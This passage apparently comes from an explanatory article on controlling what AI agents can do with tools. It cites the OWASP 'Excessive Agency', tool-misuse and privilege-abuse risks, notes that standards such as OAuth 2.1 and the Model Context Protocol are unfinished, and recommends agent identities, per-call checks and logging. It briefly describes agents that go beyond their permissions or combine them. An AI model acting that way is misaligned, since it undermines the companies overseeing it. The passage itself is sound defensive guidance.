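OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, has two lists relevant to tools, and OpenAI's guide cites both. The "Excessive Agency" entry in its 2025 list for language models attributes the problem to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The remedies correspond to choices in the fifth step: removing the tool, narrowing the credential or requiring approval. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. Both lists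 are free to use, but they are guidance, not formal standards, and a company still has to decide which of its employees should have email.

The technical standards are also unfinished. When Surapani and colleagues reviewed them as they stood on 16 August 2026, OAuth 2.1, the next version of the sign-in standard, was still a draft. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when a server refuses a call, but it covers only the link between one client and one server. No standard limited what an agent could do by combining several permissions.

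A company with one agent and a fixed set of tools can start with the two things Surapani and colleagues consider essential, an identity for the agent and a check on every call. They also consider a reliable log important for compliance. Controlling delegation between agents and limiting how data is combined become more urgent as the company adds agents. Microsoft suggests spending the next 30 to 90 days listing agents, removing broad roles and setting up complete logs before deploying more agents.
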